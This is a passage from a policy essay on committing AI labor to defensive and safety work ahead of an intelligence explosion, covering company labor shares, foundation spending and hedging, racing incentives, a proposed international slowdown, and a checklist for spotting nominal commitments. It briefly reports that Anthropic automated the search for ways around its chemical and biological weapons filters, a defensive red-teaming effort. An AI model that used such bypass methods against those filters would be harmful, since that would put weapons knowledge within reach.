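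A 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research would be a convenient time for defensive work, but it doesn't assign any labor to defense. During the wait, Anthropic could use the new model for products and keep using the old one to improve AI. If a company replaced its best model every 90 days and gave each new one entirely to defense for the first 14 days, defense would get about 16 percent of the best model's time. Defenders would also get each model first, which is especially valuable in computer security.

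Anthropic has also set goals with deadlines and checkable results. In February 2026 it promised to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters that matched what all the participants in its bug bounty (a program that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses) could do together. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic completed this on October 6 with an automated system, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic designed the test and graded itself, but it had at least said what would count as success. A serious commitment would include both a share of labor, which is easier to compare across companies, and a goal like this one, which lets people check whether the labor achieved anything.

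Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments in a White House accord on September 29. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord encourages companies to let in embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could check how a company divides its AI labor if someone assigned them to. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that those three companies also plan to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. The body could give them a common definition of safety work, but the companies would be setting the standard by which others judged them.

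### What outside funders can buy

Foundations usually state their commitments in money. Taylor announced that the OpenAI Foundation plans to invest at least $1 billion in a year, but the plan doesn't specify how much will pay for AI labor. Cotra said that more than 80 percent of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to people's salaries. She thought that in a few years AI might do better work than most of the organization's human grantees, and that most of the money should then pay for access to models or rented chips.

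She would prepare by repeatedly testing whether AI can do each grantee's work and by separately tracking what the foundation spends on AI labor. If the foundation expects crunch time in six years, it can check each year whether AI labor's share of its spending is rising fast enough. It might also favor projects that are easier to automate. If AI turned out to be especially good at mathematics, for instance, the more mathematical kinds of safety research would become a better use of money.

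Spending quickly may be hard for a foundation. At Open Philanthropy, a fairly junior employee usually found a grant and then persuaded two to four layers of managers to approve it. Nobody would want to approve a billion dollars that way, and Wiblin thought donors might hesitate for fear of wasting the money on a false alarm. Cotra worried most that AI might become excellent at technical safety or some kinds of manufacturing while it was still poor at grant-making, so the foundation's own staff would see little sign that it was time to act.

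Donors could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on when to release the money. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a public trigger for recognizing an intelligence explosion, such as AI having automated half the labor of machine learning researchers. A foundation could use the same trigger and release a tenth of its reserve at first, so that a false alarm wouldn't exhaust it.

AI companies might not sell their best models. A company far ahead of its rivals could withhold its strongest system and sell one just good enough to beat theirs. Cotra expected the leading companies to be within about a month of each other when crunch time began, and expected this competition, along with impatient investors, to force them to sell their best models. She was much less sure about what would happen after that. If each company's growth rate rises as its AI improves, the leader pulls further ahead. A developer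 may also withhold a model because it is dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Defensive organizations should therefore negotiate access early, including the security arrangements a developer would demand.

Even a company willing to sell may charge as much as the computing power would be worth for training its next model. Cotra suggested holding investments that rise with the price of computing. If a foundation has $100 million in cash for AI labor and the price triples, the money buys a third as much. If half of it had been in assets that also tripled, the foundation would have $200 million and could buy two-thirds of the original amount.

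The hedge is imperfect because shares in a company such as Nvidia can fall while computing becomes more expensive, for example if a war destroys chip factories. Owning chips is a more direct hedge. A foundation could rent them out in ordinary times and take them back for defensive work in a crisis, but it would still need a developer's permission to run the best models on them. Either investment gives the foundation a financial interest in the AI boom, which could make it reluctant to support a slowdown.

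### Does the plan give companies a reason to race?

A company that expects to do its defensive work with better AI may conclude that it should build that AI as fast as possible. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is already acting this way. According to CA23, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and plans to stop there and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

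If so, sequential work is a serious problem for the plan. In a month, 100,000 AI workers provide more than 8,000 years of labor, but they couldn't finish even the small four-discovery project above, which takes at least four months with any number of workers. The company would then have to give up its lead, persuade its rivals to wait too, or go on without the answer.

Cotra replies that defensive work is compatible with a slowdown and gives it a purpose. She hopes society will pause just before an intelligence explosion, because 12 months isn't enough time to get everything in order. Her plan covers what the AI systems should do during the pause.

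But she also said that people who think carefully about how to use a pause may often decide to advance capabilities a little further first, especially if that makes AI better at biodefense without making it uncontrollable. That can be a sound decision, but a company could make the same argument before every new model. The argument is credible only if the company names the defense that needs the better model, shows that current models can't do the work, and says in advance where it will stop.

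Amodei takes a middle position. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he still wants companies to slow down. Lifland's group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would make a slowdown possible.

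The AI Futures Project's proposal for such a slowdown, Plan A, relies heavily on AI labor. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States and China would pause improvements in AI software from about 2030 while continuing to build computing power. Developers would use the extra computing power to run very large models that reason in text people can read. They would eventually hand over to these models, which would then develop systems whose reasoning people can't read directly. AI labor would therefore go mainly to alignment, as in Carlsmith's version of the argument. Forethought's account includes no quota for vaccines or software repair.

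The same computing power would be dangerous if the agreement failed. Forethought says it would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. It cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040. Plan A tries to prevent this by putting nearly all of each country's data centers where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that leaders would destroy the data centers, since they would also have to destroy factories and robots that by then made up most of the economy.

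Forethought leans toward limiting chips first and improving software slowly, though it isn't sure this is safer. Fewer chips would mean less AI labor for defense during the slowdown, but also less for a race if the agreement collapsed. Any large reserve of AI labor could be used in such a race, including one a company sets aside for defense, because the company can reassign it to capabilities research within hours. Stockpiles and repaired software remain useful even if the agreement fails, which is another reason to turn some of the labor into finished defenses early.

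### A checklist for planners

Indicators to watch:

- **Who writes and approves code.** Cotra would track the share of code changes that AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews, because it shows how much authority companies are handing over.
- **Internal test scores.** She would like companies to publish their best ones every three months, even if they haven't released a new model.
- **The actual speed of research.** Controlled trials and counts of real discoveries are better evidence than test scores, which stop being informative once models approach the maximum.
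- **Access for outsiders.** A growing gap between the best internal models and those for sale means that independent defenders are losing ground.
- **Deployment lag.** If finished defenses are waiting for money, permits or installation, more AI research won't speed them up.

Signs that a commitment is nominal:

- The company promises a percentage without saying what it is a percentage of, or over what period.
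- The number of safety workers rises while their share of all labor falls.
- The protective team has to ask for computing power each time, and managers can take it back for the next training run.
- The company relabels existing product work as safety and starts nothing new.
- The promise takes effect only at a future threshold, and the company alone decides when it has reached it.
- Nobody has prepared projects that could use the labor on the first day.
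- No outsider can check the figures.
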